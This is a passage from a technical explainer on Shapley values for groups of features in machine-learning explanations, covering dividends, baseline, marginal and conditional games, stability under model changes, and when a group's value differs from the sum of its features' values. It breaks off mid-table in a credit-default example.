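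Using many baselines instead of one does not solve this by itself. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that drawing the absent features from the data independently of the present ones often produces impossible combinations. The resulting values may be misleading when features are highly correlated.

An analyst can remove the never-married husband by putting marital status and relationship in the same group. That group then gets 6, regardless of u. In general, merging two groups removes every input in which their values come from different people. Six groups give 64 possible inputs, 62 of which mix x and z. Merging two of the groups leaves 30 mixes.

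Merging features into a group also removes some detail. In their paper on estimation algorithms, Chen and colleagues discuss a model that could use either a person's weight or their body mass index (BMI), which are strongly correlated. Hybrid inputs that combine a weight with a BMI that doesn't match it are unrealistic, but they can show which of the two the model uses, which helps with debugging. A single value for a group containing both features would not show which one the model uses.

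Losing the separate values hardly matters for one-hot columns, because few people want to know how much of the effect of a car's colour comes from the red column alone. It is harder to decide whether to group weight and BMI, since a doctor may want one value for body size, while the engineer who maintains the model needs a value for each.

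## What does a group's value mean as a share of the output gap?

In the worked example, {a, b} has a value of 14 and {c} has a value of 10, which add up to the gap of 24. Each value is the average change in the output when that group switches from z to x, taken over every order in which the groups can switch. No single switch in the example changes the output by 14, so the 14 is not the effect of changing a and b in any one order.

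### Switching first and switching last

If {a, b} switches first, the output rises from 10 to 18. If it switches last, the output rises from 14 to 34.

| Group | Change if switched first | Change if switched last | Group value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| {c} | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 36 | 24 |

Only the last column adds up to the gap. The first-switch effects leave out the 12 that appears only when both groups are present, and the last-switch effects count it twice.

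*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) uses these quantities to classify existing methods. Some image methods cover one patch of a picture and record how much the output changes, which gives the patch's last-switch effect. The ArchAttribute method measures a group's first-switch effect.

With two groups, each group's value is midway between its effect when it switches first and its effect when it switches last. With m groups, a group is equally likely to switch in any of m positions, so these two effects each have a weight of 1/m in the average, and the value can lie outside their range. Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 6 once any two of three groups come from x. Each group adds 6 if it switches second and 0 if it switches first or last, so each has a value of 2.

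The two effects can also have opposite signs. Fumagalli and colleagues used a language model to score how positive the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" was. Adding "but" to the baseline lowered the score, while adding it to the rest of the sentence raised it, and the word's Shapley value was positive.

Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, found the reverse pattern. They trained an image classifier on dogs, cats and birds, after adding a red marker to every dog picture and 30% of the cat pictures. Adding the marker to the visible parts of a cat picture raised the cat score when those parts gave only weak evidence of a cat, but lowered it when the evidence was already strong. They also found this reversal in ordinary photographs. In one picture of a stove, adding the fire to a set of patches that already looked like a stove lowered the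 stove score from 9.00 to 7.80. They selected these photographs because the reversal occurred in them, so the examples don't show how common it is. A group can therefore raise the output on average even though the output at x would be higher without it.

### Dividends

To see what goes into the average, we can divide the output into the parts that different sets of features produce. The dividend of a set Q, written D(Q), is the part of its worth that none of its smaller subsets produces. It is also called the Harsanyi dividend, after the economist John Harsanyi. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) defines dividends one size at a time, starting with single players:

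D(Q) = v(Q) − v(∅) − Σ D(R), summed over every non-empty set R that is smaller than Q and contained in it.

In the worked example, D({a}) = 12 − 10 = 2 and D({b}) = 10 − 10 = 0. For the pair, D({a, b}) = 18 − 10 − 2 − 0 = 6. The same method gives 4 for {c}, 12 for {a, b, c}, and 0 for {a, c} and {b, c}. These are the coefficients in the formula for h, because every feature goes from 0 to 1.

*Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition* (Zheng, Deng and Zhang, 2023) illustrates the idea with the sentence "It was raining cats and dogs outside." A language model may have learned that "raining cats and dogs" means heavy rain. Hiding any one of the four words removes the idiom's effect on the output, so that effect belongs to the dividend of all four words together.

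Dividends can be negative. *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (Kępczyński and Skibski, 2026) gives a game in which each of two players is worth 1 alone, and the two together are also worth 1. Each player has a dividend of 1, so the pair has a dividend of −1. The earlier late-payments example is similar, because either very late payments or income could raise the output to about 1 without the other.

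### From dividends to group values

Let t(Q) be the number of groups that have at least one feature in Q. We can say that Q touches these groups. The value of group j is then

φⱼ(w) = Σ D(Q) / t(Q), summed over every set Q that touches group j.

The proof uses the same simple pieces as the uniqueness proof for Shapley values. Each piece is a unanimity game u_Q, which is worth 1 if every feature in Q is present and 0 otherwise. By the definition of dividends, a coalition's worth is v(∅) plus the dividends of all the non-empty sets it contains, so

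v = v(∅) + Σ D(Q) · u_Q, summed over every non-empty set Q.

Now suppose that features can only arrive in whole groups. Every feature in Q is present exactly when all the groups that Q touches are present, so u_Q becomes a unanimity game between those t(Q) groups. As in the uniqueness proof, each of these groups gets 1/t(Q) and the others get 0. Multiplying these shares by D(Q) and summing over all sets Q gives the formula above.

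If every feature is its own group, t(Q) is the number of features in Q, and the formula gives the ordinary Shapley values. Kępczyński and Skibski prove another special case, in which one group counts as a single player and all other features remain separate. They divide each dividend by the number of features in Q outside the group, plus one for the group itself.

He and colleagues also state how the dividends of the two games are related. The dividend of a set of groups is the sum of the dividends of all feature sets that touch exactly those groups. (Their printed formula omits the word "exactly": it also includes feature sets that touch other groups.)

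Applying the formula to the worked example gives:

| Feature set | Dividend | Groups touched | Share of {a, b} | Share of {c} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| {c} | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| {a, b} | 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| {a, b, c} | 12 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | | 14 | 10 |

Dividends also explain the first-switch and last-switch effects. Fumagalli and colleagues show that a group that switches first adds only the dividends of sets entirely inside it, which total 2 + 6 = 8 for {a, b}. A group that switches last adds the dividends of all sets that include any of its features, which total 2 + 6 + 12 = 20 for {a, b}. The difference between the two effects is therefore the total of the group's interactions with other groups, which is 12 for both groups in this example.

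### How groups share interactions

The formula gives a group the full value of an interaction that stays inside it, but splits the value when the interaction spans several groups. Suppose that "raining cats and dogs" raises a model's score for bad weather by 12, but only when all four words are present. If the four words form one group, that group gets all 12. If "raining" is one group and "cats and dogs" is another, each gets 6. Adding up the words' individual Shapley values would instead give 3 to "raining" and 9 to "cats and dogs".

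The equal split doesn't depend on how many features each group contains. It follows from symmetry, since the 12 disappears if either group is absent. Giving three words more credit than one word would require a different rule.

The same applies to negative dividends. Suppose a lender's model uses credit scores from two agencies. Either score alone raises the output by 1, and both together also raise it by 1. If the scores are in different groups, each group gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. If they are in the same group, that group gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and its value no longer shows that the scores overlap.

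### What a group value doesn't tell us

We can't tell from a group's value which of its features mattered. As we saw earlier, {a, b} could also get 14 from a model that ignored b. We also can't tell whether the group depended on other groups. Kępczyński and Skibski describe a game in which A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D together produce another. If A and B are merged into one player, its value is 1, because it produces one unit on its own. If A and C are merged instead, the value is also 1, because the merged player gets half of each unit, even though it produces nothing without B or D.

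A group value of zero can be particularly misleading, because large effects may have cancelled out. In the earlier model a − b + c, where every feature goes from 0 to 1, the group {a, b} gets zero. If a had stayed at 0, the output would have been 0 instead of 1, so it would be wrong to conclude from the group's value that a didn't matter.

In this example, the group never changes the output when its features switch together. But a group's value can also be zero when the group changes the output every time. Suppose a model predicts a harvest of 20 tonnes with no watering or rain, 26 with watering alone, 28 with rain alone, and 22 with both, because the field is then too wet. The amount and frequency of watering form one group, and rain is the other. Watering raises the output by 6 if it switches first and lowers it by 6 if it switches last, so its average contribution, and therefore its value,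 is 0. Rain raises the output by 8 if it switches first and lowers it by 4 if it switches last, so its value is 2, the entire gap.

Reporting the first-switch and last-switch effects next to each value would reveal the second kind of cancellation. This requires at most two model outputs per group besides h(x) and h(z), and an exact calculation of the group values already includes those outputs. Reporting these effects wouldn't reveal the first kind, because both are zero for {a, b} in the model a − b + c. An analyst has to look at the features separately to find that kind.

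A group value is also a poor guide to what would happen if only that group changed. In the worked example, switching a and b from their values in x back to their baseline values lowers the output by 20, not 14. To tell a rejected applicant whether paying off their debts would be enough to get a loan, the lender should run the model with the new debts instead of subtracting the debt group's value.

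Even that calculation would only predict what the model would do. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) distinguishes explaining a model from explaining the system it models, and treats the match between the two as a separate question. For example, a model might predict a higher risk of death for patients who take many medicines, because sicker patients take more of them. The medicines could then have a large positive group value even if they keep the patients alive.

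Expressing group values as percentages of the gap can be confusing. In the worked example, {a, b} accounts for 14/24 of the gap, or about 58%. But if two groups have values of 30 and −28, the gap is only 2, and their shares are 1,500% and −1,400%. It's usually clearer to give the values in the units of the model's output.

### How the baseline changes the meaning

If the baseline is another person or a reference point, such as a blank image, a group's value is its contribution to the difference between the output being explained and the baseline's output. For tabular data, *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* warns that a neutral reference point rarely exists, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the values substantially. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) cites advice from Google to use a single baseline only when there is an informative value to compare with.

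Using an average as the baseline determines what a value of zero means. In their paper on estimation algorithms, Chen and colleagues explain a linear model's output for a person of exactly average height and weight. With the mean as the baseline, both features get a value of zero, and so would a group of the two, however strongly the model depends on them.

The baseline can also turn an interaction between groups into an effect of one group. In the worked example, suppose c is 1 in the baseline, so z = (0, 0, 1). Changing a and b is then enough to add the full 12 from the term 12abc, so the group {a, b} gets all 12 instead of 6. Its value rises from 14 to 20. The value of {c} falls to 0, and the gap is now 34 − 14 = 20.

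Many explanations use a set of baselines instead of one, often a sample of the training data. As *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) describes, this compares the explained input with each baseline in turn. A group's value is then the average of its values across these comparisons, and the group values add up to

h(x) − (the average of h(z) over all the baselines).

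For example, averaged over the baselines (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), {a, b} gets (14 + 20)/2 = 17 and {c} gets (10 + 0)/2 = 5. The average baseline output is (10 + 14)/2 = 12, so the gap is 34 − 12 = 22, which equals 17 + 5.

Group values explain why the output differs from the average output, but *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that there may be no input whose output equals that average. If a model outputs 1 for the 70% of applicants it accepts and 0 for the rest, the average output is 0.7. The group values for an accepted applicant add up to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, but no applicant has an output of 0.7.

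Averaging over baselines can also hide differences. If an applicant's income raises their score by 8 compared with a poorer person and lowers it by 8 compared with a richer one, the average is zero. A narrower set of baselines may be more informative, and *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing baselines to fit the question. For example, it may be more useful to compare a bank customer who has a new account and no mortgage with customers in a similar financial situation than with average customers, many of whom own homes and have older accounts.

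Jullum and colleagues instead average over likely values of the absent features, so their group values can differ. These values also add up to the model's output at x minus its average output.

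## What should stand in for the groups that are absent?

We can fill in the absent groups with a single baseline z or average over many possible values. The two common ways of averaging can give nonzero credit to different groups.

### Three versions of the group game

For a set A of groups, let x_A be the explained input's values for all the features in those groups, and let "rest" stand for the features in all the other groups. Let X be an input drawn at random from the data, and let E denote an average over such draws. The three games are:

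- Baseline game: w(A) = h(x_A, z_rest)
- Marginal game: w(A) = E[h(x_A, X_rest)]
- Conditional game: w(A) = E[h(x_A, X_rest) | X_A = x_A]

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) treats all three as averages over a distribution for the absent features. In the baseline game, that distribution has all its probability on z.

In practice, the marginal game is the previous section's average over many baselines, where the baselines are the rows of a background dataset. Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *QuadraSHAP* that this keeps the absent features' relationships with each other but ignores their relationships with the present ones. The conditional game takes both into account. Suppose an applicant has large debts and only the debt group is present. The marginal game averages over everyone's income, while the conditional game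 averages over the incomes of people with similar debts.

The marginal and conditional games divide the same gap, h(x) − E[h(X)]. Many papers call the marginal game "interventional" and the conditional game "observational".

### Credit for a group the model never uses

Suppose a lender has data on 100 people, with two groups of features. The finances group contains salary and savings, which are either both high or both low for each person. The housing group contains ownership and floor area, and everyone either owns a large home or rents a small one.

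| | Owns a large home | Rents a small home |
|---|---|---|
| High salary and savings | 40 | 10 |
| Low salary and savings | 10 | 40 |

The model gives a score of 10 to people with a high salary and high savings, and 0 to everyone else. It never uses the housing group. The explained input x is a homeowner with a high salary and high savings. In the baseline game, z is a renter with a low salary and low savings.

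| | Baseline game | Marginal game | Conditional game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth with no groups | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Worth with finances | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Worth with housing | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Worth with both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Value of finances | 10 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Value of housing | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

The 8 in the conditional game is the average score of the 50 homeowners, 40 of whom score 10. Learning that someone owns a large home raises the expected score from 5 to 8, and housing gets half of this increase because it is added first in half of the orders. If all homeowners and no renters had high salary and savings, the two groups would each get 2.5.

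Conditional values can even give housing credit for raising a score that is as low as possible. For a homeowner with low salary and savings, the output is 0, and the conditional values are −6.5 for finances and 1.5 for housing. The marginal values are −5 for finances and 0 for housing.

The marginal game describes the model's function, since a group that the function ignores is always a dummy. The conditional game describes what we can infer about the prediction from the groups that are present, whether or not the model uses them.

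### The case for each game

The marginal game suits a lender that has to justify a decision. Miroshnikov and colleagues cite Regulation B, a US rule that requires lenders to notify people whose credit applications they decline. The notice has to explain which attributes in the model contributed to the decision. Housing contributed nothing in the example, so a rejected applicant who bought a large home would still be rejected. The marginal game is also easier to compute, because it needs only the model and a dataset.

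However, the marginal game, like the baseline game, can run the model on impossible inputs. Lin and colleagues cite work showing that developers can hide a model's reliance on sensitive features from such methods by changing its outputs only on unrealistic inputs. The conditional game never uses those inputs, so its results are harder to manipulate.

The conditional game also suits a scientist who wants to learn about the data and uses the model only as a tool. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the real outcome equals the model's output plus noise that is independent of the features, the model and the outcome have the same conditional values. However, an auditor who saw a conditional value of 1.5 for housing couldn't tell whether the model used housing or only something correlated with it.

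Miroshnikov and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application. The marginal or baseline game seems better for explaining why a particular model made a particular decision, because a reason that played no part in the calculation is hard to defend.

### Independent groups remove the disagreement

The two averages differ only if the present groups carry information about the absent ones. This is why the two group games are identical when the groups are independent of each other. The proof by Miroshnikov and colleagues takes one line for any set A of groups:

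E[h(x_A, X_rest) | X_A = x_A] = E[h(x_A, X_rest)].

The left side is a coalition's worth in the conditional game, and the right side is its worth in the marginal game. They are equal because X_rest is independent of X_A, so knowing X_A doesn't change the distribution of X_rest. Every coalition then has the same worth in both games, so the group values are the same too.

Dependence between features in the same group doesn't matter, because in both averages all the features of an absent group are drawn together. If the players were single features, the same argument would require every feature to be independent of all the others, which is rare in real data.

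The groups have to be jointly independent to guarantee that the marginal and conditional games agree. Pairwise independence isn't enough. Suppose a and b are the results of two fair coin tosses and c records whether they match. Any two of these are independent, but a and b together determine c, so the two games disagree about the coalition of a and b if the model uses c.

If the groups are only roughly independent, the two games are close. A coalition's worths in the two games can differ by at most the range of the model's outputs times the total variation distance between the distributions of X_rest with and without the condition. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the lending example, 80% of homeowners have high salary and savings, compared with 50% of everyone, so the distance is 0.3. The outputs have a range of 10, so the worths can differ by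 at most 3, which is the actual difference between 8 and 5.

Independence between groups helps the baseline game too. If the groups are independent and x and z are both random draws from the data, every hybrid input has the same distribution as a real input, so the implausible combinations that remain between groups, such as the never-married husband, disappear.

### A product of two features

Grouping is essential to this result, as Miroshnikov and colleagues show with the model f = X₂ · X₃ and the groups {1, 2} and {3}. The model does not use X₁, but X₁ and X₂ may be related. The pair is independent of X₃, and all three features have mean zero.

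In both games, the average output is zero when only one group is present, because the absent group's factor averages to zero. When both are present, the output is x₂x₃, so each group gets x₂x₃/2 in either game.

Now suppose that the three features are separate players. In the marginal game, X₁ is a dummy and the other two get x₂x₃/2 each, so the sum for {1, 2} still equals the group value. In the conditional game, X₁ can stand in for X₂. Let e = E[X₂ | X₁ = x₁] be the average value of X₂ among inputs with the same X₁ as x. The coalition of X₁ and X₃ is then worth e · x₃ instead of zero, and the Shapley formula gives

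φ₁ = e · x₃/6,

φ₂ = x₂x₃/2 − e · x₃/3,

φ₃ = x₂x₃/2 + e · x₃/6.

The summed value for {1, 2} is x₂x₃/2 − e · x₃/6, which differs from the group value whenever e and x₃ are both nonzero.

For example, let X₁ be an exact copy of X₂, with x₁ = x₂ = 2 and x₃ = 3. The output is 6, and the group values are 3 and 3. The conditional values of the three separate features are 1, 1 and 4. Adding a copy that the model never uses has moved credit from X₂ and its copy to X₃, because the output is known once X₃ and either X₁ or X₂ are known. X₃ completes such a pair in four of the six orders, and X₁ and X₂ complete one in one order each.

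The example depends on the interaction between the two groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions of each group, the summed values are also the same under both games.

### Models that agree on the data

Many models with different formulas can fit the same data almost equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Miroshnikov and colleagues consider two features that are nearly equal, a third that is independent of them, and the family of models

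f = (1 + α)x₁ + (1 − α)x₂ + x₃,

where α is between 0 and 1. Since x₁ and x₂ are almost the same, changing α barely affects the predictions on real data. But the marginal values of the first two features are (1 + α)x₁ and (1 − α)x₂. If both features are 1, they get 1 each when α = 0, and 2 and 0 when α = 1. The conditional values stay close to 1 and 1. The group {1, 2} gets 2 for every α.

The effect has no upper limit. For example, suppose the model is 100(x₁ − x₂), and both features equal a common quantity, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, plus independent noise with standard deviation 0.0001. Its predictions are typically about 0.01 in size, so on real data it almost matches a model that always outputs 0. Yet when both features are close to 1, their marginal values are about 100 and −100.

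Miroshnikov and colleagues prove that the conditional Shapley values of two models never differ by more than the models' predictions do, if differences are measured by their root mean square over the data. Marginal values have no such guarantee if mixing features from different people often produces combinations that real people almost never have. Two models can make the same predictions for all real people but different predictions for these combinations, and marginal values depend on both sets of predictions.

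Grouping dependent features removes many of the unrealistic combinations, so there are fewer inputs where a hidden disagreement can affect the explanation. If the groups are independent, the marginal values equal the conditional values and have the same guarantee.

### Experiments on stability

To test this, Miroshnikov and colleagues simulated data in which X₁ and X₂ were almost proportional to each other and X₃ was independent of both. The outcome was 3X₂X₃ plus a little noise. They trained two tree-based models on the same 25,000 samples, one with XGBoost and one with a method they call GBM. The XGBoost model made almost no use of X₁, while the GBM model used it heavily.

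The two models' predictions had a root-mean-square difference of about 0.09. Their marginal values differed by 0.181 for X₁, 0.186 for X₂ and 0.051 for X₃. When X₁ and X₂ were grouped, the group's values differed by only 0.052. The paper gives 0.49 for the group {3}, probably a misprint for 0.049, since the text describes both group differences as about half the difference between the models.

In a second experiment, they trained five XGBoost models on datasets with different amounts of noise in X₁ and X₂, and compared each model with the true formula, 3X₂X₃. The table gives root-mean-square differences from the true formula:

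| Noise level | Predictions | Value of X₁ | Value of X₂ | Value of group {1, 2} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.069 | 0.674 | 0.682 | 0.038 |
| 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.334 | 0.336 | 0.032 |
| 0.0025 | 0.056 | 0.284 | 0.288 | 0.029 |
| 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.214 | 0.228 | 0.044 |
| 0.01 | 0.064 | 0.067 | 0.075 | 0.027 |

All five models predict about equally well. Without noise, X₁ determines X₂ exactly, so the data can't show which of them matters. The model in that case used both about equally, and its separate values were off by about ten times as much as its predictions. The group values were always closer to the truth than the predictions were.

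The researchers designed these data to have extreme dependence. They also used a real dataset of credit card customers, with 20 features after they removed sex, marital status and age. They trained a CatBoost model and a GBM model on 27,000 customers to predict default. The models ranked another 3,000 customers about equally well, with AUC scores of 0.801 and 0.795 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They then clustered the features by dependence into 15, 12, 10 or 6 groups. For all four partitions, the two models' group values differed less in total than their values for single features. With six groups, the total difference was about as large as the difference between the models' predictions. The reduction was smaller than in the simulations, which the researchers attribute to weaker dependence and to the similarity of the two models.

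A stable explanation isn't always better. In the first simulation, one model used X₁ and the other didn't, so the marginal values correctly differed. As with weight and BMI, a group value hides this difference from an engineer who needs to know which feature the model uses. Grouping makes more sense for a company that retrains its model every month and doesn't want its explanations to change when its predictions barely do.

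### Limits on how much group values can change

Lin and colleagues derive upper bounds that hold for all three games. Suppose that replacing the model h with h′ changes every coalition's worth by at most ε. A group's value is a weighted average of differences between two worths, so it changes by at most 2ε. For m groups, the Euclidean length of the change in the whole list of values, which is the square root of the sum of squares, is therefore at most

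2√m · ε.

For separate features, d replaces m in the bound. Putting 100 features into 4 groups thus reduces the factor from 20 to 4, but only because the list of values is shorter. The limit for any single value is 2ε in both cases, so the bound doesn't show that a group's value is more stable than a feature's.

The choice of game matters more, because it determines ε. For the conditional game, ε is the largest difference between the two models on inputs that can occur. For the baseline and marginal games, the general bound uses the largest difference on any input, whether or not it can occur. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two logistic regression models with coefficients (5, 0, 3, 1) and (0, 5, 3, 1). If the first two features are always equal, the models make identical predictions on real data. Their conditional Shapley values were nearly identical, but their baseline and marginal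 values could be very different.

The conditional game does worse when the explained input changes. If the model's output changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, then moving from x to x′ changes the baseline or marginal group values by at most

2√m · L · ‖x − x′‖.

In the bound for the conditional game, L + 2BK replaces L, where B is the largest absolute output and K measures how quickly the distribution of the absent features changes with the present ones. In simulations with correlated features, small changes to the input affected the conditional values most. If the groups are independent, K is zero for coalitions of whole groups, and this disadvantage disappears. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative because they cover the worst case.

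### Estimating the conditional game

A dataset rarely contains many rows that match x exactly in the present groups, so an analyst usually has to estimate the conditional game. One approach is to model the distribution of the absent features given the present ones and draw samples from it. Another is to fit a regression that predicts h's output from the present features alone. This estimates the coalition's worth because the average is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error. Every coalition except the empty and full ones needs its own regression, so m groups require 2ᵐ − 2 regressions.

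*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids training all these models by using TabPFN, a neural network already trained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a table of examples as input and makes predictions without further training. On an abalone dataset with eight features, it was 3.3% more accurate than the previous best method and took about 4 minutes instead of 12 hours, although it ran on a graphics processor and the older method didn't. On census data with 14 features, it took three days instead of 35 but was slightly less accurate. It generally did worse when the explained model's output changed in jumps, as a random forest's does.

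Olsen and Christensen tested only separate features, but the regression also works unchanged for groups, because it requires just a list of the features present in each coalition. Putting the 14 census features into five groups would reduce the number of regressions from 16,382 to 30.

*shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that estimates conditional Shapley values and lets users list groups of features to treat as players. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) notes that the popular shap package mainly estimates marginal values. Two analysts with the same model, data and groups may therefore get different answers if one uses shapr and the other uses shap, even if neither has made a mistake.

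## When does a group's value differ from the sum of its features' values?

In the worked example, a and b have separate Shapley values of 9 and 7, which add up to 16. When they are treated as a group, they get 14, and the other 2 goes to c. Both methods divide the same gap of 24, so we can't use efficiency to choose between them.

### Two ways to share an interaction

The difference comes from how each method shares out dividends. When the features are separate players, the features in a set Q split the dividend D(Q) equally, and a group collects the shares of its members:

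summed value of group j = Σ D(Q) · |Q ∩ Gⱼ| / |Q|,

where |Q ∩ Gⱼ| is the number of features in Q that belong to group j. When the groups are the players, the t(Q) groups that Q touches split the dividend equally:

group value of group j = Σ D(Q) / t(Q).

Both sums run over every set Q that touches group j. The table shows what fraction of a dividend the group gets for several kinds of interaction:

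| Features in the interaction | Share when summing | Share as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the group, none from elsewhere | 1 | 1 |
| One from the group, one from another group | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two from the group, two from another group | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two from the group, one from another group | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| One from the group, two from another group | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Nineteen from the group, one from another group | 19/20 | 1/2 |

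In the worked example, the two methods differ only in how they divide the term 12abc. The group {a, b} gets 2/3 of it when we sum the values of a and b, and 1/2 when we treat the group as a single player, so the difference is 12 · (2/3 − 1/2) = 2.

The two methods can therefore differ only if at least three features interact and the groups involved contribute unequal numbers of them. The example of the red and blue cars had one such interaction, between the red column, the blue column and income, with a dividend of −12. Summing gave colour 2/3 of this dividend (−8) and grouping gave it 1/2 (−6), which is why the value for colour was 2 when summed and 4 as a group.

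*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) reports a similar result for the importance of features across a whole dataset. Two-way interactions between groups cancel out of the difference between a group's importance and the sum of its features' importances, so only higher-order ones can contribute. The paper suggests using this difference to measure the strength of higher-order interactions between features from different groups. A large difference shows that such interactions exist, but a difference of zero doesn't rule them out. An interaction among four features, two from each of two groups, adds nothing to the difference, and positive and negative dividends can offset each other.

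### A theorem about when they agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that the summed value and the group value are equal under two conditions. The first is that the model is additive across groups, meaning that it is a sum of separate functions, one for each group:

h(x) = h₁(x₁) + … + hₘ(xₘ),

where xⱼ stands for all the features in group j. The second is that the groups are independent of each other. Features may interact and depend on each other in any way inside a group. Both methods then give group j the value

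hⱼ(xⱼ) − E[hⱼ(Xⱼ)],

which is the difference between its own function's output at x and that function's average output.

The proof uses the conditional game. For any set S of features,

v(S) = v₁(S ∩ G₁) + … + vₘ(S ∩ Gₘ),

where vⱼ is the average of hⱼ given the features of group j that are in S. Additivity splits the average into one part for each group. Independence then allows us to ignore what S reveals about the other groups.

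Every feature outside group j is a dummy in the game vⱼ, so the Shapley values of the features in the group sum to vⱼ(Gⱼ) − vⱼ(∅). Adding the whole group at once changes vⱼ by the same amount whichever other groups are already present, so the group's value is also vⱼ(Gⱼ) − vⱼ(∅).

Jullum and colleagues state the second condition for pairs of groups, but the proof needs all the groups to be jointly independent. Take the earlier example of two coin tosses, a and b, where c is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, and add another independent toss, d. Any two of the groups {a}, {b} and {c, d} are independent. The model cd is additive across these groups, but when all four features are 1, the values of c and d sum to 5/8, while the group {c, d} has a value of 2/3.

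Independence matters only for the conditional game. In the baseline and marginal games, additivity across groups is enough to make the two values equal.

In the conditional game, dependence can create dividends between features even when the model has no interactions. Suppose a model's output is simply a, the features b and c are exact copies of a, and the gap is 1. Knowing any one of the three features is enough to know the output, so each gets 1/3, and the values of a and b sum to 2/3. If {a, b} is instead treated as a group, it gets 1/2 and {c} gets the other 1/2.

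The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A model with an interaction between one feature in each of two groups is not additive across groups, but the table shows that this kind of interaction doesn't make the two values differ. Jullum and colleagues say that real applications rarely meet their conditions, and that failing to meet them doesn't make either method invalid.

*Fast-DataShapley* (2025) extends the equivalence to training data, where the players are training examples and a coalition's worth depends on the model trained on it. The same limit applies. If three examples are useful only when a model learns from all of them, a group containing two of them gets 2/3 of the benefit when their separate values are summed, but 1/2 when the group is treated as a single player.

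### Simulations with ten features

Jullum and colleagues also tested what happens when the conditions fail. They drew ten features from a Gaussian distribution and gave every pair the same correlation of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They partitioned the features in two ways, into three groups of four, four and two features, and into five groups of two.

They used the conditional game and estimated each average from 1,000 random draws. At each of 100 test points, they calculated the average absolute difference between the summed values and the group values. They rescaled all the models to have a standard deviation of 1 to make the differences comparable.

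Three of the models used a weighted sum of the features. The first had no interactions, the second added products of features in the same group, and the third added products of features in different groups. The other three models followed the same pattern, but with cosines in place of the weighted features and a more complicated interaction between pairs:

g(s, t) = st + st² + s²t.

For the first three models, correlation increased the difference between the two methods, but products between groups did not. The difference was generally larger with three groups than with five. Jullum and colleagues suggest that having more features in each group may add variance to the summed values.

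The unequal group sizes may be another reason. If all ten features were exact copies, each would get 1/10 of the gap. The five groups of two would get 1/5 each by either method. The groups of four, four and two would get 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 if their features' values were summed, but 1/3 each if each group were valued as a single unit.

A further experiment fixed the correlation inside groups at 0.87 and varied only the correlation between groups. The differences stayed small when the correlation between groups was small, as the theorem suggests. Any increase in this correlation increased the difference with three groups, but only a strong correlation did so with five.

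### A result that doesn't fit

When one of the cosine models had interactions between groups, the two methods differed greatly even with independent features, and adding correlation didn't seem to increase the difference. This is surprising because every interaction in this model is between just two features, one from each of two groups, so the dividend formulas imply that the two values should be exactly equal.

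We can check this for the interaction g between features 1 and 5. Suppose that x₁ = 1 and x₅ = 2, and that all the features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of g is then:

| Features present | Average of g |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 1 |
| Feature 5 | 2 |
| Both | 8 |

The dividends are 1 for feature 1, 2 for feature 5 and 5 for the pair. Feature 1 therefore gets 1 + 5/2 = 3.5, and feature 5 gets 2 + 5/2 = 4.5. The other eight features are dummies in this game, so they add nothing to the summed values.

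If the groups are the players, the group containing feature 1 affects g only through feature 1, and the group containing feature 5 affects it only through feature 5. The four numbers in the table stay the same, so the groups also get 3.5 and 4.5. The whole model is a sum of such interactions and cosines of single features, so by linearity each group's value must equal the sum of its features' values at every test point.

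The difference must come from either estimation error or some detail of the set-up that Jullum and colleagues didn't report. Ordinary sampling error seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they describe no such difference for the cosine model with interactions inside groups when the features were independent, and that model used the same function g and the same number of draws.

The simulation is therefore not good evidence that pairwise interactions between groups make a group's value differ from the sum of its features' values. Results for the corresponding model with simple products matched the formulas.

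### More late payments, less blame

Chen and colleagues, in their study of feature groups in finance, show that a borrower's record can get worse while the summed value for that record falls. This is a stronger case against summing than a difference between two methods, which doesn't show that either is wrong.

Their example uses the model

σ(−10 + 10 · late + 10 · owed − 10 · score),

where σ is the logistic function and the output is the probability of default. We can read "late" as the number of late payments, "owed" as the amount overdue and "score" as an external credit score, all in arbitrary units. The baseline is zero for all three. One borrower has the values (2, 2, 2), and another has more late payments, with (4, 2, 2). The outputs, rounded to whole numbers, are:

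| Features taken from x | Borrower with late = 2 | Borrower with late = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| late | 1 | 1 |
| owed | 1 | 1 |
| score | 0 | 0 |
| late, owed | 1 | 1 |
| late, score | 0 | 1 |
| owed, score | 0 | 0 |
| late, owed, score | 1 | 1 |

Only one output changes noticeably. With four late payments, "late" alone is enough to outweigh the credit score. This gives the following values:

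| | Borrower with late = 2 | Borrower with late = 4 |
|---|---|---|
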